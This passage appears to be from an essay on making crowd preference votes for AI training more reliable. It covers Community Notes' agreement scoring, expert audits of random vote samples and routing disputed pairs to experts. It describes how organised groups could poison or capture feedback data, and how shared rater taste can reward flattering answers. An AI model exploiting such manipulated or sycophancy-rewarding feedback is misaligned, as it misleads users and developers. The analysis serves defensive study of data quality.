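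This check prevents false approval but does not help a good note that organised raters have voted down. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, between 5% and 20% of raters could block the notes they targeted. When about 12% consistently voted down every helpful note, no helpful notes appeared. Requiring agreement gives each side something like a veto, so in AI training it could let a determined minority keep a subject out of the data.

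The formula also can't detect errors that both sides share. If left-leaning and right-leaning users all enjoy flattery, a flattering answer gets a high helpfulness score. X uses only one dimension of viewpoint because more dimensions might pick up differences in tone or humour instead of ideology. For chatbot answers, dividing people by whether they know the subject might be more useful than dividing them by politics.

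SpaceXAI has already given a version of Grok extra training on these judgements, using Community Notes data. The model helps to write new notes, which human raters judge like any others. In June 2026 the company's AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, so its notes were about one and a half times as likely to appear as other notes. The training may partly explain this, but the AI writer also selects promising posts, discards weak drafts and deletes notes that are doing badly.

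Requiring agreement lowers the risk that one faction controls the feedback, but it gives more influence to whoever sets the threshold and decides which disagreements count. On X, the company that runs the scoring formula also writes more than half of the notes that appear. It publishes the code and, after two days, the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. They couldn't do this for a chatbot company that kept its users' ratings private.

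### Expert checks on a random sample

A developer can estimate how many votes are wrong by drawing some at random and having experts judge the same pairs without seeing the votes. Suppose experts judge the pairs for 200 of 100,000 votes and disagree with 30 of the votes, or 15%. The error rate among all the votes is then probably between 11% and 21%.

| Votes rejected out of 200 | Likely number of wrong votes among 100,000 |
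|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than 1,500 |
| 30 | 11,000 to 21,000 |
| 60 | 24,000 to 37,000 |
| 100 | 43,000 to 57,000 |

These ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Their width depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of votes, so a developer could estimate the error rate of ten million votes just as precisely with 200 checks. Halving the margin of error would take about 800 checks. At $100 each, roughly the cost of a label in *TASTE*, 200 checks would cost $20,000, compared with $10 million for having experts judge everything.

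The same checks can correct a result. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 62% of the 100,000 contests. In the 200 checked contests, experts overturn 23 votes for A and 7 for B, a net loss for A of 16 votes, or 8 percentage points. The corrected figure is 54%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The 200 expert judgements alone would give a margin of 7 points. Matching the combined estimate would take nearly 350 expert judgements, so the votes save about 150 of them despite being biased.

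This works better for rankings than for training labels, because a developer can estimate from the audit that about 15,000 votes are wrong but can't tell which ones. The developer can improve the labels by having experts check separate groups of pairs. If experts reject 30% of the votes for longer answers and 10% of those for shorter ones, the developer can set target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 for the two groups instead of treating every vote as certain.

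Like agreement checks, a small random sample can miss a targeted attack. If false votes affect 1% of pairs, a random sample of 200 pairs has a 13% chance of including none of them. Subjects on which someone could profit from false votes therefore need their own samples.

Experts also make mistakes. If 15% of votes are wrong and the expert independently errs on 10% of pairs, they will disagree on 22%, and the audit will overstate the crowd's error rate. On matters of taste there may be no error to measure, because people can legitimately prefer different answers, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. An audit is most useful where experts agree closely with one another.

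The arithmetic is well established, but apparently no one has published a measurement of how much such an audit improves a trained model. The closest working example is X's check on requested ratings, which also compares a controlled sample with the full set of votes, though the ratings come from ordinary contributors rather than experts.

An expert audit of a sample of votes can expose capture of the votes, but it shifts influence to whoever draws the sample and picks the experts. If the experts check 200 of 100,000 votes, each check stands for 500 votes, and changing ten verdicts shifts the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points. The small sample also makes it practical to have an outside body draw it and a second panel repeat the checks.

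### Sending hard cases to experts

A developer who wants to correct individual labels can collect several votes per pair, keep the label where voters agree, and send the rest to experts. In the earlier study of hate speech on TikTok, the expert rejected 4% of the crowd's unanimous labels and 28% of its split ones. At those rates, if 600 of 1,000 items were unanimous and 400 were split, the expert would change about 24 unanimous labels and 112 split ones. Reviewing only the split items would catch 82% of the labels the expert would change, for 40% of the cost of reviewing all 1,000.

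The saving depends on how many items are disputed. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues' method classed 29% of pairs as ties. Sending only those to experts would cut the expert bill by 71%, but nobody has tested whether the resulting model would be as good as one trained entirely on expert labels.

On Community Notes, a similar kind of sorting has measurably reduced the work of raters. SpaceXAI's AI writer uses one model to pick posts on which a note is likely to succeed and another to withdraw notes that are failing. Miller and colleagues report that its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of the notes displayed, so each of its displayed notes took about a quarter as many ratings as a displayed note from other writers. However, the system saves people's time by avoiding hard cases, which a developer who wants better labels needs someone to resolve.

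AI models can help to find doubtful labels, but they are worse at replacing them. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. In one, six reward models voted on each label, and the labels that most of them rejected were either removed or reversed. Yeh and Li then used another reward model to score the trained models. Compared with no cleaning, removing the rejected labels raised the average score on all four datasets, while reversing them lowered it on three. This suggests that experts could judge the rejected pairs so that developers don't have to discard them, though Yeh and Li didn't test this.

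If pairs go to experts only when voters disagree, experts never see the errors that all voters share. A pair in which a flattering answer wins every vote, for example, counts as easy. An organised group could also avoid review by voting unanimously on a subject that few others ask about, or overload the experts by creating disputes elsewhere. If a reward model selects the pairs instead, experts miss those it wrongly rates as easy. Adding a random sample of "easy" pairs to the experts' work would reveal errors that either method misses.

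Much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 concerned length and format, on which a specialist's view is just one more preference. A developer would do better to reserve experts for disputes about facts or safety, and to keep split votes as mild preferences in other disputes.

This design gives experts fewer labels to decide, but these are the most contested, so a slanted instruction can have as much effect as before while changing far fewer labels. Whoever defines "difficult" also gains influence. For example, a company could send complaints about its own product to experts it had chosen and leave praise to the crowd. Publishing the definition before voting starts would make this easier to spot.
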